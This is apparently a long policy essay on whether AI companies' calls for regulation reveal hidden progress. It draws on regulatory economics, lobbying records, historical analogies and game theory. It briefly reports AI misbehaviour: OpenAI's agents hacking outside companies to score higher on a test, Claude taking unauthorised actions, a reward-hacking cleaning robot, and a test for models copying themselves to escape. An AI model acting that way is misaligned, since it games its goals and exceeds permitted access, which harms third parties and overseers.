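### Rules that cost rivals more

In *Raising Rivals' Costs*, Salop and Scheffman (1983) explained why a dominant company might prefer raising its competitors' costs to undercutting their prices. A price war costs the largest company the most, because it loses money on more sales and can only hope to earn it back later. If rivals' costs rise instead, they immediately produce less, so the dominant company can raise its price or win customers. It profits even if no rival goes out of business. Salop and Scheffman mention government regulation as one way to raise rivals' costs, and note that a mandatory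 product standard may exclude rivals while costing the dominant company almost nothing.

Suppose one large company and ten small ones sell similar AI subscriptions. A new law makes each of them spend $10 million a year on testing and paperwork, however many customers it has:

| | Large company | Each small company |
|---|---|---|
| Customers | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Profit per customer before the law | $20 | $15 |
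| Yearly profit before the law | $200 million | $3 million |
| Compliance cost per customer | $1 | $50 |
| Yearly result with the same customers | $190 million profit | $7 million loss |

The small companies close, leaving 2 million customers without a supplier. If half of them go to the large company, it earns another $20 million a year, which is twice what the law costs it. It needs 500,000 new customers to break even. If there were only one small competitor, the large company could win all 200,000 of that competitor's customers and still lose $6 million a year, unless it also raised its price.

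The example works by driving competitors out. In *Raising Rivals' Fixed Costs*, Hviid and Olczak point out that the traditional theory concentrated on variable costs, which grow with each sale. Higher variable costs push up competitors' prices even if every competitor stays in business. In Salop and Scheffman's model, raising competitors' costs is profitable if it raises the price at which the dominant company can sell its existing output by more than it raises that company's average cost. The company gains little if customers would rather stop buying than pay more.

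A rule can have this effect and still be worth having. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) gives two examples from the economist Sam Peltzman. Proving that a new drug is safe and effective is expensive, and established companies can afford it far more easily than small innovators. The Dodd-Frank reforms of 2010 were meant to make banks safer, but the cost of complying led many smaller banks to close.

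Lawmakers often try to avoid this by exempting small companies from AI laws. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, was aimed at models that cost more than $100 million to train. The state's SB 53, passed in 2025, puts its heaviest duties on frontier developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. Such a law raises costs for the biggest companies but not for their smallest rivals, so a big company that supports it is very unlikely to be trying to drive out startups.

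An exemption can still discourage a challenger from growing. If the law in the example applied only to companies with more than a million customers, a company just below that limit would earn about $15 million a year. Above it, the company would have to pay the $10 million and need almost 1.7 million customers to earn as much as before.

Frontier companies also compete with one another, and any of them could easily afford a cost of $10 million. A rule would hurt a rival more if the rival could not comply by spending money. For example, a law might require developers to be able to withdraw a dangerous model after release. A company that keeps its weights on its own computers can do this easily, but one that has published its weights cannot.

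### Capturing the regulator

The economist George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that an industry usually acquires its regulation, which is then "designed and operated primarily for its benefit". One of Stigler's examples was the US oil industry, which had obtained limits on imports. The limits cost consumers about $5 billion a year in higher prices, and Stigler thought the industry would have been equally happy with $2.5 billion in cash. But a cash subsidy would have attracted new refiners, and the existing ones would have had to share it. Stigler concluded that any industry with enough political power will try to control who may enter it. The US Civil Aeronautics Board, for instance, had not allowed any new major airlines since the board's creation in 1938.

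A licensing agency for AI, which Altman recommended to Congress in 2023, could work in a similar way. Its officials would need to know what a safe model looks like, and they would probably ask the companies already making models. The resulting standard might fit those companies' models and exclude a different but equally safe design.

Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, suspects this motive when a market leader asks for rules. He argues in Hardcore Software that such a company believes it has a huge lead and knows where the technology is going. Leaders are often wrong about where the technology is going. When the telephone company AT&T settled an antitrust case in 1982, it gave up its local networks to keep its long-distance business, and treated mobile phones as an afterthought. If Sinofsky is right, a call for regulation suggests that a company thinks it is ahead, but the lead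 it has in mind may be the one everyone can see in its sales.

Stigler's theory has well-known weaknesses. It does not easily explain why the United States abolished much of its regulation of airlines and trucking within about a decade of his article. An essay in ProMarket marking the article's fiftieth anniversary also argues that Stigler overclaimed and treated each industry as if all its members wanted the same thing. The objection about industry unity matters here because many AI companies disagree about regulation. In July 2026, while the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind were proposing various forms of oversight, Nvidia's Jensen Huang and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg argued for wide access to powerful AI, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war*.

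Stigler also noticed that politics tends to favour small companies. Under the oil import limits, the smallest refineries received quotas equal to 11.4% of the oil they processed, and the largest received 3.8%. Legislators may therefore exempt AI startups because they need votes, and the exemption is weak evidence of the motives of the large companies that accept it.

### Moralists and profiteers

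Bruce Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) describes how people with opposite motives can support the same law. Baptists want bars closed on Sundays because they consider drinking wrong, and bootleggers want them closed so that they can sell illegal liquor without legal competition that day. The Baptists campaign in public, which gives politicians a respectable reason to act.

Yandle had gone to Washington in 1976 to review costly regulations, expecting to teach regulators some economics. To Yandle's surprise, some industry representatives feared that the reviewers would abolish the rules. They valued the protection from competitors more than they minded the cost.

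In AI, people who fear that the technology will cause a catastrophe would be the Baptists, and companies hoping to shut out competitors would be the bootleggers. The comparison is imperfect because the head of an AI company may be both. It also gives no reason to dismiss the Baptists, since how much bootleggers earn from a ban has no bearing on whether Sunday drinking does harm. If Anyone Builds It's *Isn’t this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders to increase status* likewise argues that executives may well exploit talk of danger, but that only a study of the technology can show whether it is dangerous. Platformer's *The case for a little AI regulation* argues that not every safety rule is regulatory capture, and notes that some challengers to the leading companies also want government to intervene.

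### Replacing state laws with a national one

A company may ask for a law because it expects a worse one otherwise. Suppose a strict state law would cost it $50 million a year, and a milder national law would cost $10 million and override the state's. If the state law has a 40% chance of passing, its expected cost is $20 million, so the company saves $10 million on average by supporting the national law. The company would prefer no law at all, but that may not be a realistic choice. The Lead's *Why tech bosses are both pushing AI and warning against it* (2023) offered this explanation for executives' warnings about extinction. It argued that after the scandals over social media, they knew some regulation was inevitable and wanted to help shape it.

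American AI companies have openly asked for relief from state laws. In March 2025, OpenAI proposed to the White House that companies cooperating voluntarily with the federal government be shielded from these laws. Later that spring, much of the technology industry backed a plan to stop states from regulating AI for ten years. Amodei publicly opposed it, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from a budget bill.

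Whether a company's proposal would override state laws is therefore some evidence of its motive. If the national law would leave stricter state laws in force, the company cannot be supporting it to escape them. A company that supports overriding them may still be sincere, since fifty different sets of rules are a burden and a national regulator might regulate better than the states.

### Danger as advertising

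Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, coined "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts a technology's advertised powers as real but calls them frightening. Vinsel originally applied the term mostly to critics, who help a company's publicity without meaning to. Vice's *Big Tech Wants You to Think AI Will Kill Us All* discussed the idea in connection with warnings from the companies selling the technology.

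Similar complaints multiplied as the warnings grew louder in 2026. Serazio's *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (2026) argued that warnings of extinction also advertise the technology's extraordinary power. Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) argued that insiders who issue them are claiming their own work is supremely important and deserves unprecedented investment. It added, correctly, that the warnings have not hurt business. But the models also improved greatly in the same period, so the companies might have grown as fast without the warnings.

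Advertising of this kind probably works better on investors than on customers, because customers can try a public model, while investors are paying for models that do not exist yet and cannot be tested. If a company does exaggerate to impress investors, the public will tend to overestimate its unreleased models. Someone who believes the advertising theory should therefore be less inclined to infer a secret breakthrough from a warning.

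Warning of danger has drawbacks as a sales technique, however. Officials who believe that a model is dangerous may force it off the market, as they did with Fable 5 in June 2026. Nvidia and Meta also need investors and customers to be excited about AI, yet Huang and Zuckerberg present it as something to spread widely. Alexander adds that AI experts outside the big companies, who have no product to sell, are just as worried as those inside them.

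In *Dear AI Companies*, Cal Newport demands that the companies act on their warnings or stop issuing them. He argues that if they believe AI will probably do terrible harm, they should use everything they have to stop every laboratory, and if they do not believe it, they are "laundering the anxiety of millions" for their shareholders' benefit. But a company that sincerely fears AI might keep developing it because it expects its competitors would continue even if it stopped, so its failure to stop would be poor evidence that it was lying.

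### How AI companies try to influence policy

These mechanisms show how a company could gain from asking for rules. For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues held 17 interviews with AI policy experts in January and February 2024 to find out what AI companies actually do. The participants included a current and a former congressional staffer, academics, and people from think tanks and advocacy groups. Most worked in the United States and a few in Europe, and none worked at the time for a company that develops general-purpose AI. The interviewer showed participants a list of ways to influence policy and asked which ones mattered most in AI.

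Wei and colleagues count an outcome as regulatory capture only if it harms the public interest and results from industry influence. Most participants did not think this had already happened to US AI policy. The majority described fears of weak rules or none at all, which is nearly the opposite of the theory that big companies want strict rules to keep competitors out.

Only three interviews touched on companies using AI policy against competitors, and in two of those the expert doubted that it was happening. One said that the idea of regulatory barriers to entry "just simply doesn't apply" when a single training run costs a billion dollars, because that cost already keeps small companies out. This argument has weakened since Anthropic disclosed how little computation some of its leading models needed. The other expert reasoned that AI companies had no market position to defend because their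 products were not yet commercially successful, but by late 2026 the companies did have a market position to defend.

The experts gave several reasons a company might still support regulation. One thought that some companies really care about public safety. Another suggested that a large company might want the law to require what it already does, so that it spends nothing more and its competitors have to catch up. A third thought companies might support rules when a competitor was doing something politically unpopular.

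The most common channel of influence was agenda-setting, which came up in 15 of the 17 interviews. Companies shape which problems officials discuss, for example by presenting their own safety policies as a model for legislation, or by moving the debate to technical details they know better than anyone else. Direct advocacy, such as private meetings and dinners, came up in 13 interviews. In nine, experts mentioned companies' control over information, including OpenAI's decision to publish less about GPT-4 than about earlier models. A company can therefore have a political reason to keep research secret, even if nothing in it is alarming.

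Wei and colleagues did not choose their participants at random and asked only about influence that might harm the public. The participants spoke before the United States had any law on general-purpose AI to enforce. Still, lobbying records support the impression that industry dominates the discussion. The number of lobbyists working on AI in the United States rose by 120% from 2022 to 2023, and industry had hired 85% of them. Wei and colleagues also cite reports that many companies support regulation in public but are much less supportive in private.

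#### OpenAI and the EU's AI Act

One of those reports, *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023), used documents that Time had obtained through freedom of information requests. In September 2022, OpenAI sent European officials a seven-page paper on the draft AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI. OpenAI argued that general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 should not automatically count as "high risk", a label that would have brought strict duties on transparency and human oversight. It wanted those duties to depend on how somebody used the system.

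OpenAI also asked the EU to drop an amendment covering AI that produces text or images a person could mistake for human work. It wanted exemptions for some uses in education and hiring, such as drafting exam questions or job descriptions, and permission to make urgent safety changes without waiting for a long official review. The version of the law the European Parliament approved in June 2023 left out the amendment and put lighter duties on powerful general-purpose models. Microsoft and Google had lobbied in the same direction, so it is hard to say how much of this OpenAI caused.

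The paper does contrast with OpenAI's public position, although it came eight months before Altman told Congress that the most powerful systems should need a licence. OpenAI told Time that it had written the paper at policymakers' request, and that the Act had changed a great deal since. A company can also want strict rules for future systems and light ones for what it sells today without contradicting itself. But that combination suits OpenAI's business very well, and in May 2023 Altman was still complaining about the Act and suggesting that OpenAI might leave Europe if it could not comply.

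The timing also counts against treating calls for regulation as a sign of hidden progress. OpenAI had apparently finished pretraining GPT-4 shortly before it sent the paper, so it was asking for lighter rules while it had an undisclosed system far stronger than GPT-3.

#### Money on both sides

AI companies and their leaders now also fund election campaigns. In 2023 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz promised to support candidates who shared its opposition to what it called misguided regulation. One expert told Wei and colleagues that many elected officials took this as opposition to any regulation of general-purpose AI. In August 2025 Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were among the founding donors of Leading the Future, a political group that prefers a light national framework to separate state laws. The group raised about $125 million that year. Meta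 has put tens of millions of dollars into its own political groups.

Anthropic has funded the other side, giving $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards and opposes overriding state laws unless strong national ones replace them. A donation of that size costs more than a speech, but a company might make it out of conviction or to improve its standing with regulators and customers.

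Brockman and Anthropic's leaders both know what the strongest unreleased models can do, yet they have paid for opposing campaigns. This is some evidence against the idea that a shared, frightening secret drives calls for regulation, and it suggests that inside knowledge alone does not determine which laws an executive wants. The evidence is weak because people can see the same thing and disagree about the remedy, and because Brockman later joined Altman in asking for limits on superintelligence.

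### Cigarettes, social media and CFCs

Other industries have asked for rules, and in some cases the companies' private knowledge has since become public. Philip Morris, which makes Marlboro and sold about half of all cigarettes in the United States, supported regulation by the Food and Drug Administration for years before Congress passed it in 2009. Its smaller competitors opposed the law, and critics called it the "Marlboro Monopoly Act". The law restricted advertising, which a small brand needs more than a famous one, and made it harder to launch new products. Leading public-health groups also supported it, much as Yandle would have predicted.

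Philip Morris's support for regulation revealed no new danger, since everyone knew by then that smoking kills. The industry had kept its important secrets while it was resisting regulation. In *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, Kayser-Bril (2026) recalls that cigarette executives met at a New York hotel in December 1953 to discuss the evidence against their product, and decided to call for more research. Kayser-Bril contrasts this with AI companies, which constantly talk about future risks. If tobacco is any guide, a company that knows its product is already doing harm is more likely to cast doubt on the evidence than to ask for a regulator.

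Facebook's case was different. In March 2019 Zuckerberg asked governments for new internet rules on harmful content, elections, privacy and moving data between services. The company was under investigation over its handling of users' data, and California had passed a privacy law the year before. Zuckerberg wanted a common framework instead of rules that varied by country and state. Facebook could afford to comply with such a framework more easily than a startup could.

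Documents that the former employee Frances Haugen released in 2021 showed that Facebook's researchers had found Instagram made body image problems worse for some teenage girls. Zuckerberg's four requests did not include rules on teenagers' mental health. Someone who inferred from the 2019 appeal that Facebook was hiding something would have been right, but the appeal would not have helped them guess what it was.

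The chemical company DuPont is the best example of a request that did reflect private knowledge. It was the world's largest producer of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. In 1974 two chemists warned that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet light. DuPont opposed strict limits for more than a decade. It also looked for substitutes but cut back that work around 1980, when further regulation had begun to seem unlikely.

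In September 1986, DuPont changed its position and supported international limits on CFCs. It also indicated that substitutes could be ready in about five years if regulation created a market for them. From its own research, it had a good idea of which chemicals might work and what they would cost. The substitutes would be much more expensive than CFCs, so few customers would buy them while CFCs remained freely available. Limits would turn this unprofitable research into a business in which DuPont was well placed.

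DuPont had public reasons for the change too. British scientists had reported a large seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica in 1985, and the US government was pressing for a treaty. Historians disagree about how far ahead of its competitors DuPont was, and other companies knew about many of the possible substitutes. Self-interest, new science and private knowledge all gave DuPont reason to support limits. The resulting treaty, the 1987 Montreal Protocol, has been very successful, so DuPont's profits were no reason to reject the limits.

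DuPont's inside knowledge was mainly about how it could adapt to a limit on CFCs. It had no secret proof that they were more dangerous than outside scientists thought. It would have had much more to lose by supporting a limit if it had no prospect of a substitute. Its announcement was therefore reasonable evidence that it had made progress on substitutes, but poor evidence that it knew of a greater danger to the ozone layer.

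An AI company could be in a similar position if it had privately found a cheap way to meet a strict safety standard. Or it might know how to train a leading model with computation below a proposed law's threshold, and support the law because it expected to be exempt. In either case, its call for regulation would reflect a real technical secret, but outsiders looking only for a frighteningly powerful model would miss it. They would do better to ask what the company would have to know for that particular rule to cost it little and its competitors a lot.

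## The explanation from precaution

An executive may also ask for rules because they fear what AI will soon be able to do, and public information is enough to cause that fear. As Amodei points out in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, AI could hardly write one sensible line of code four years earlier, and it now writes most of the software at the leading AI companies. Anyone who used the public models over those years could see much of this progress. Someone who expects as much progress in the next four years, and knows how slowly legislatures work, may well want them to start now.

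The fear may also be about systems that do not exist yet. When Altman asked the US Senate for a licensing agency in May 2023, he also said that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and did not plan to in the next six months. In a statement collected by AI Impacts (2023), he said he expected OpenAI to find something some day that it did not understand and have to pause, "but we don't see that yet". In written answers after the hearing, OpenAI supported licences for "future generations" of the most capable models.

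Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment (making AI behave as its developers intend), gave a similar view in September 2026. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #81* (2026), he put the risk of human extinction within a decade above 10% but judged current models low-risk.

### Statements older than the companies

Several people who now ask for rules did so, or wrote about AI's dangers, before they had an AI company to protect. In October 2014, Musk told an audience at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that AI probably needed regulatory oversight, perhaps at the international level. He helped found OpenAI fourteen months later. He had already invested in the AI company DeepMind by the time of the speech, so he was not a complete outsider.

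In March 2015, nine months before OpenAI launched, Altman argued in a blog post that governments should regulate the development of superhuman machine intelligence. He suggested confining the most advanced work to computers with no network connection. He also wanted a human to approve each step by which software improved itself, which is close to what Amodei proposed in November 2026.

Altman said the same in private. In May 2015 he wrote to Musk that humanity almost certainly could not stop itself from developing AI, so it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. He promised that the project would "aggressively support all regulation". The email became public years later, when Musk sued OpenAI. Altman was not writing for voters or officials, but he may have wanted to please Musk, who had already called for oversight.

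Amodei dates his work on AI's risks to 2016, five years before he co-founded Anthropic, and links to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a paper he wrote with colleagues while at Google. The paper describes dangers but does not ask for laws. In one of its examples, a cleaning robot earns a reward when it sees no mess, so it learns to stop looking. OpenAI's agents did something similar when they hacked into at least two outside companies to score higher on a test, as Axios reported in July 2026. The behaviour that alarmed Amodei in 2026 was an example of a problem he had written about ten years earlier.

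None of these people could have been reacting to a hidden version of today's models. Google researchers did not publish the transformer, the network design behind those models, until 2017.

### Outsiders who ask for the same rules

If alarm came from seeing internal models, people who had never seen one should be less alarmed. In early 2023, the nonprofit Future of Life Institute asked all frontier companies, in a public letter, to stop developing more powerful models for six months. According to Gizmodo, the signers included Musk, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio. Bengio is the best comparison because he worked at a university rather than a frontier company, while Musk founded xAI that same year. Altman, who had access to internal models, wanted less than the signers did. He told the Senate that audits and safety standards mattered more than a pause of fixed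 length.

According to Axios, the calls for a slowdown in 2026 also came first from outsiders (AI sceptics, academics and local opponents of data centres) and later from company founders and chief scientists. Some outsiders still want more than the companies do. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) called for a pause in AI research and development as soon as possible, followed by an attempt to negotiate a slowdown with China. Amodei considers a pause neither feasible nor desirable. Lifland belongs to the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group whose founder left OpenAI in 2024, before any of the models now in question existed.

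So people can reach this view without access to an internal model, but insiders may still have seen something new. People who find AI most frightening may refuse to work on it, and those who do work on it have salaries and shares as reasons to play down the danger. Insiders would then be calmer than outsiders given the same evidence, and an alarming internal model might only raise their concern to the outsiders' level. Public events offer an explanation for the insiders' change of tone in 2026. The employees' petition came out on July 28, a week after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face.

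### Why a sincere company might not stop

Newport's demand that the companies act on their warnings or stop issuing them assumes that a company could make the world much safer by stopping its AI work. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement signed by employees, disputes this, saying that each company and each country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. Axios called the situation a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by acting selfishly, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither did.

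Suppose two companies, A and B, share a market worth 100, and each must either race or slow down. If they choose the same speed, they get 50 each. If only one races, it gets 80 and the other gets 20. The chance of a disaster is 10% if both slow down, 25% if one races and 40% if both race. The head of each company counts a disaster as a loss of 100, so a 10% chance of one subtracts 10 from the company's result. The results are:

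| | B slows down | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A slows down | A 40, B 40 | A −5, B 55 |
| A races | A 55, B −5 | A 10, B 10 |

If B slows down, A gets 40 by slowing down too and 55 by racing. If B races, A gets −5 by slowing down and 10 by racing. A does better by racing in either case, and so does B, so they end up with 10 each when they could have had 40 each by both slowing down.

Suppose a law fines a company 20 for racing. Racing while the rival slows down then brings in 35, less than the 40 from slowing down together. Racing while the rival also races brings in −10, worse than the −5 from slowing down alone. Both companies therefore slow down and neither pays the fine. Each ends up 30 better off than without the law, so both can sincerely want it even while they race today.

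OpenAI has taken roughly this position since May 2023, when it suggested that developers might agree to limit how fast frontier capability grows each year. In July 2026, according to Axios, Altman wanted the government, rather than any one company, to make such decisions. The fine works only if someone can tell whether a company is racing, which is one reason Amodei wants embedded evaluators. It also works only on companies the law can reach. Amodei puts the American lead over Chinese models at rarely more than six to twelve months, and Lifland thinks making AI safe will take many years of slowdown. A slowdown that long would outlast the lead, so it would require an agreement with China.

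The head of an AI company may even believe that stopping would make matters worse. In a comment on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), the forum user RogerDearnaley gives an example. If AI has about an 80% chance of turning out well when one company develops it quickly, but only 60% when a rival does, then that company's withdrawal from the race doubles the chance of a bad outcome, from about 20% to 40%. Anthropic has argued similarly, in a passage that Lawfare quotes, that if powerful AI is coming anyway, it is better to have developers who care about safety at the frontier.

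### Where the defence becomes an excuse

The result of the game changes if the disaster is bad enough. If A slows down alone, it gives up 30 in market share and lowers the chance of disaster by 15 percentage points. Slowing down is therefore the better choice, whatever B does, if the head of A counts a disaster as a loss of more than 200, which is twice the value of the market. An executive who believes that AI could kill everyone should presumably count the loss as far more than that.

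Such an executive can still justify racing by arguing that slowing down alone would hardly reduce the risk. If it lowered the chance of disaster by only one percentage point, the loss from a disaster would have to exceed 3,000 for slowing down to be worthwhile. The disagreement with Newport is therefore more about how much difference one company can make than about whether executives are sincere.

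A company far behind the leaders can plausibly claim to make little difference, but this is harder to accept from a leader, because its rivals speed up to match it. Amodei admits that leading "also accelerates the field". He defends being ahead with what he calls a race to the top, in which good safety practices spread because recruits and customers prefer companies that have them. He says he asks recruits who chose Anthropic because of some practice to tell the companies they turned down, and that those companies soon become much more interested in the practice. But if rivals copy Anthropic this readily, its restraint should make more difference than is assumed in the game. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic's racing makes others race too. He adds that a company can also set an example from second place, as Amodei concedes.

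Believing that one's own company is the safest is no better as a general defence, since every company can believe it. Altman wanted someone other than Google to build advanced AI first. Amodei, according to Lawfare, left OpenAI because he feared it was not taking the dangers seriously enough. Each helped to start a new company, which added two competitors to the race.

The game also leaves out time. A real company can slow down a little, see whether its rivals follow, and speed up again if they don't. "We can't stop alone" is a reason not to quit the race for good, but a poor reason not to try something smaller. The excuse also gets harder to maintain once a legislature is considering a law, because a company in A's position should support a rule that would stop it from racing. If a company instead finds a fatal flaw in every draft, it probably prefers to race.

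### What the petition, the resignations and the delay cost

Signing the July petition was easy, since it called only for the means to slow AI down later. The number of signatures rose from 1,171 to more than 1,200 (Nolan, 2026), and then to 1,324 (quoted in Willison, 2026). OpenAI had helped shape the wording and Altman publicly supported the idea, so the company's staff were hardly defying their employer. Signing may have been more awkward at Meta, where Zuckerberg published an essay on the same day in favour of spreading powerful AI widely.

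The number of signatories is more informative than the cost. Competing companies hide their internal models from one another, so a single secret is unlikely to have prompted more than 1,200 people at several of them to sign. Either each company's staff had seen something alarming, or they were all responding to public knowledge. The comments some signatories added mostly suggest the second. Stephanie Chan writes of being surprised every few months in recent years by how fast AI advances, and Dawn Song cites tests in which AI agents found and exploited flaws in real software. Shengjia Zhao's comment that the companies are "very close" to AI that outdoes the best people on almost every measure may draw on inside knowledge, but it is still a forecast.

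Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic that September, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, according to the Center for AI Safety. By early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit and called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026). OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when necessary.

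Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, mentions advertisements for entry-level jobs at Anthropic that pay around $400,000 a year. Coxon and Robinson probably gave up at least that much in yearly pay unless they found equally well-paid work. Coxon also left about two months before Anthropic sold shares to the public. Employees who leave a company usually lose the shares they have not yet earned, which could be worth far more than a year's salary. This is a large sacrifice for an individual and good evidence that both believed what they said. It is not evidence that their employers were sincere, since both resigned in protest at how those employers behaved. Their complaints also did not concern an undisclosed system.

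Anthropic's sacrifice as a company is harder to estimate. On November 30, Amodei announced that it had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. He wrote that no incident had prompted the decision. If Anthropic is not satisfied with its progress by January, it will wait longer. It is also moving more than 100 technical staff from the teams that build new models to safety and security, according to Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*.

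Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic's capability index lends this some support. The company's public models have recently improved at a rate of about 2.6 points every six weeks, and Fable 5.2 is only 3 points ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. If Anthropic stood still for six weeks while OpenAI advanced at the same rate, it would lose most of that lead.

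Anthropic is continuing smaller-scale research, however, and Amodei expects it to make up "some (but far from all)" of the delay. The company could also use its stronger internal model from November to improve its products for months without a new pretraining run. Another forum user, Archimedes, asks whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining and would have spent those weeks on later training stages anyway. The November model makes that plausible, though a third user replies that someone would probably expose a fake pause. RogerDearnaley thinks safety problems slowed OpenAI by about as much that autumn, in which case Anthropic may have lost little ground.

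Using its forecasting model, Lifland's group estimates that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, a figure Lifland considers slightly too low. The group expects a larger effect from Anthropic's 14-day wait before using a new model to improve future ones. If the company kept to that rule throughout the coming acceleration, full automation of AI research would arrive about two weeks later, and automation of nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later.

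Anthropic's shares rose by 15.9% on the day of the announcement, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026). Other news may have contributed, but investors who expected serious damage would have been more likely to sell. Moving the staff costs little compared with the $81 billion that Anthropic had raised eleven days earlier. At $400,000 each, 100 people earn $40 million a year, or about 0.05% of that sum. The bigger loss is the work they would otherwise have done on new models.

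So the delay appears to have hurt Anthropic somewhat, but not a great deal, which makes it moderate evidence of real concern. It is weak evidence of a hidden breakthrough, because the model that reduced the harm from the delay was only months ahead of the public one, and Anthropic published that model's scores four days later.

### Speeding up while asking to slow down

Critics point out that the companies accelerated while calling for restraint. Less than two months after Amodei's September essay, AP (2026) reported METR's finding that Anthropic was developing its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. Anthropic released Opus 5.5, Haiku 5.5 and Fable 5.2 between September and November. At OpenAI, Altman spoke in July of the need to pace development, and the company released GPT-6 Astra in September and GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

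Karpf believes Amodei means what he writes, but thinks his concern "clearly takes a back seat to his commercial ambitions", since he was not worried enough to delay selling shares. Karpf also argues that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic, for example by making its competitors do testing that it already does.

The acceleration alone doesn't tell us much about sincerity, because in the two-company game a company races whether it is frightened or only pretending to be. The two kinds of company should differ more where competition constrains them less. Amodei wants the law to make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next one, but Anthropic has adopted only 14 days for itself, as an experiment. A sincere company might well do less alone than it would accept for everyone. But Lifland estimates that the longer wait would postpone full automation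 of AI research by about two months, so most of the benefit depends on a law that does not exist.

The sale of shares is more awkward for Anthropic. The company can argue that it needed the money to keep up with its rivals, but it now has public shareholders who expect growth, and it will have to justify any longer pause to them. Anthropic had already paused some training that summer after Claude took unauthorised actions, and had moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). Each team could return to its old work once it had met set security criteria. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that such steps were a good start but that the frontier needed "predictable, verifiable pacing", not slowdowns that each company decides on as it goes.

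## Past calls for regulation compared with what the companies then had

If executives ask for rules because they have seen something secret, their requests should come mostly when what their companies have is far ahead of what the public can use. This can be checked for earlier requests, because much of what the companies had at the time is now public.

A company almost always has an unreleased model, so the comparison needs a threshold. Here, a "large lead" means a working model at least six months of progress ahead of anything the public can use. Six months is the top of the normal range for such leads in late 2026. A call for regulation counts as a hit for the suspicion that these calls reveal hidden progress if the company had a large lead at the time, and as a miss if it did not. A company that had a large lead but did not call for regulation counts as a silence.

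### Musk and the governors in 2017

On July 15, 2017, Musk told US governors meeting in Rhode Island that AI was a rare case in which government should act before harm occurred. He wanted an agency that would first find out what the companies were doing and then write rules. He was co-chair of OpenAI at the time, so he did have the access to AI research that he claimed.

The most famous AI system that summer was AlphaGo, which Google's DeepMind had built to play the board game Go. In May it had beaten Ke Jie, the world's top-ranked player, three games to none.

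OpenAI had an unannounced program that played a simplified, one-against-one version of the video game Dota 2. According to a timeline OpenAI published later, the program narrowly won its first game against a semi-professional on July 8, a week before Musk's speech. The public learned of the program four weeks after the speech, on August 11, when it beat a leading professional on stage at the game's world championship. In an email that OpenAI later published, Musk called that victory the "triggering event" for the company's next step. This suggests that he saw it as the turning point and had not been concealing a breakthrough in July.

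DeepMind also had an unpublished system, AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go entirely by playing against itself. It won 100 games to none against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. *Nature* published the work in October 2017, but DeepMind had submitted it in April, so the program existed when Musk spoke. However, it belonged to OpenAI's main competitor, and there is no public evidence that Musk knew about it.

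Each program could play only one game, and amateurs soon found odd tactics that beat the Dota program. The 2017 research that mattered most for today's AI was the transformer, which Google researchers had publicly posted online a month before the speech. Musk's later lawsuit against OpenAI made many of the company's early emails public, and these contain no evidence of a stronger system from that year, so his warning counts as a call for regulation that did not point to hidden progress.

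### OpenAI's requests in 2023

OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond*, published in February 2023, is seldom cited, but it is the clearest example of a call for regulation from a company that had more than the public knew. It is about artificial general intelligence, AI that could do most human work. According to the collection by AI Impacts, it said that companies like OpenAI should submit to independent audits before releasing new systems. It also called for public standards for when to stop a training run, and for major governments to have insight into training runs above a certain size.

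Readers of the February statement who suspected that OpenAI had a much stronger unreleased model were right. The company had finished pretraining GPT-4 about six months earlier and did not release it until March 14. The public was using GPT-3.5, and competitors would need most of a year to match GPT-4.

GPT-4 was only partly secret. On February 7, Microsoft opened a preview of a chatbot in its Bing search engine and said it ran on a new OpenAI model more powerful than ChatGPT. In March, Microsoft confirmed that the model was GPT-4, so some members of the public had been talking to it for weeks without knowing its name.

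Altman's testimony to the US Senate on May 16 went further than the February statement. When a senator asked which reforms he would impose if he could, he proposed a new agency to grant and withdraw licences for the most capable systems. He also wanted models to pass tests before release, such as one for whether a model can copy itself and escape onto other computers, and he wanted independent experts to audit them. He suggested an international body like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear programmes.

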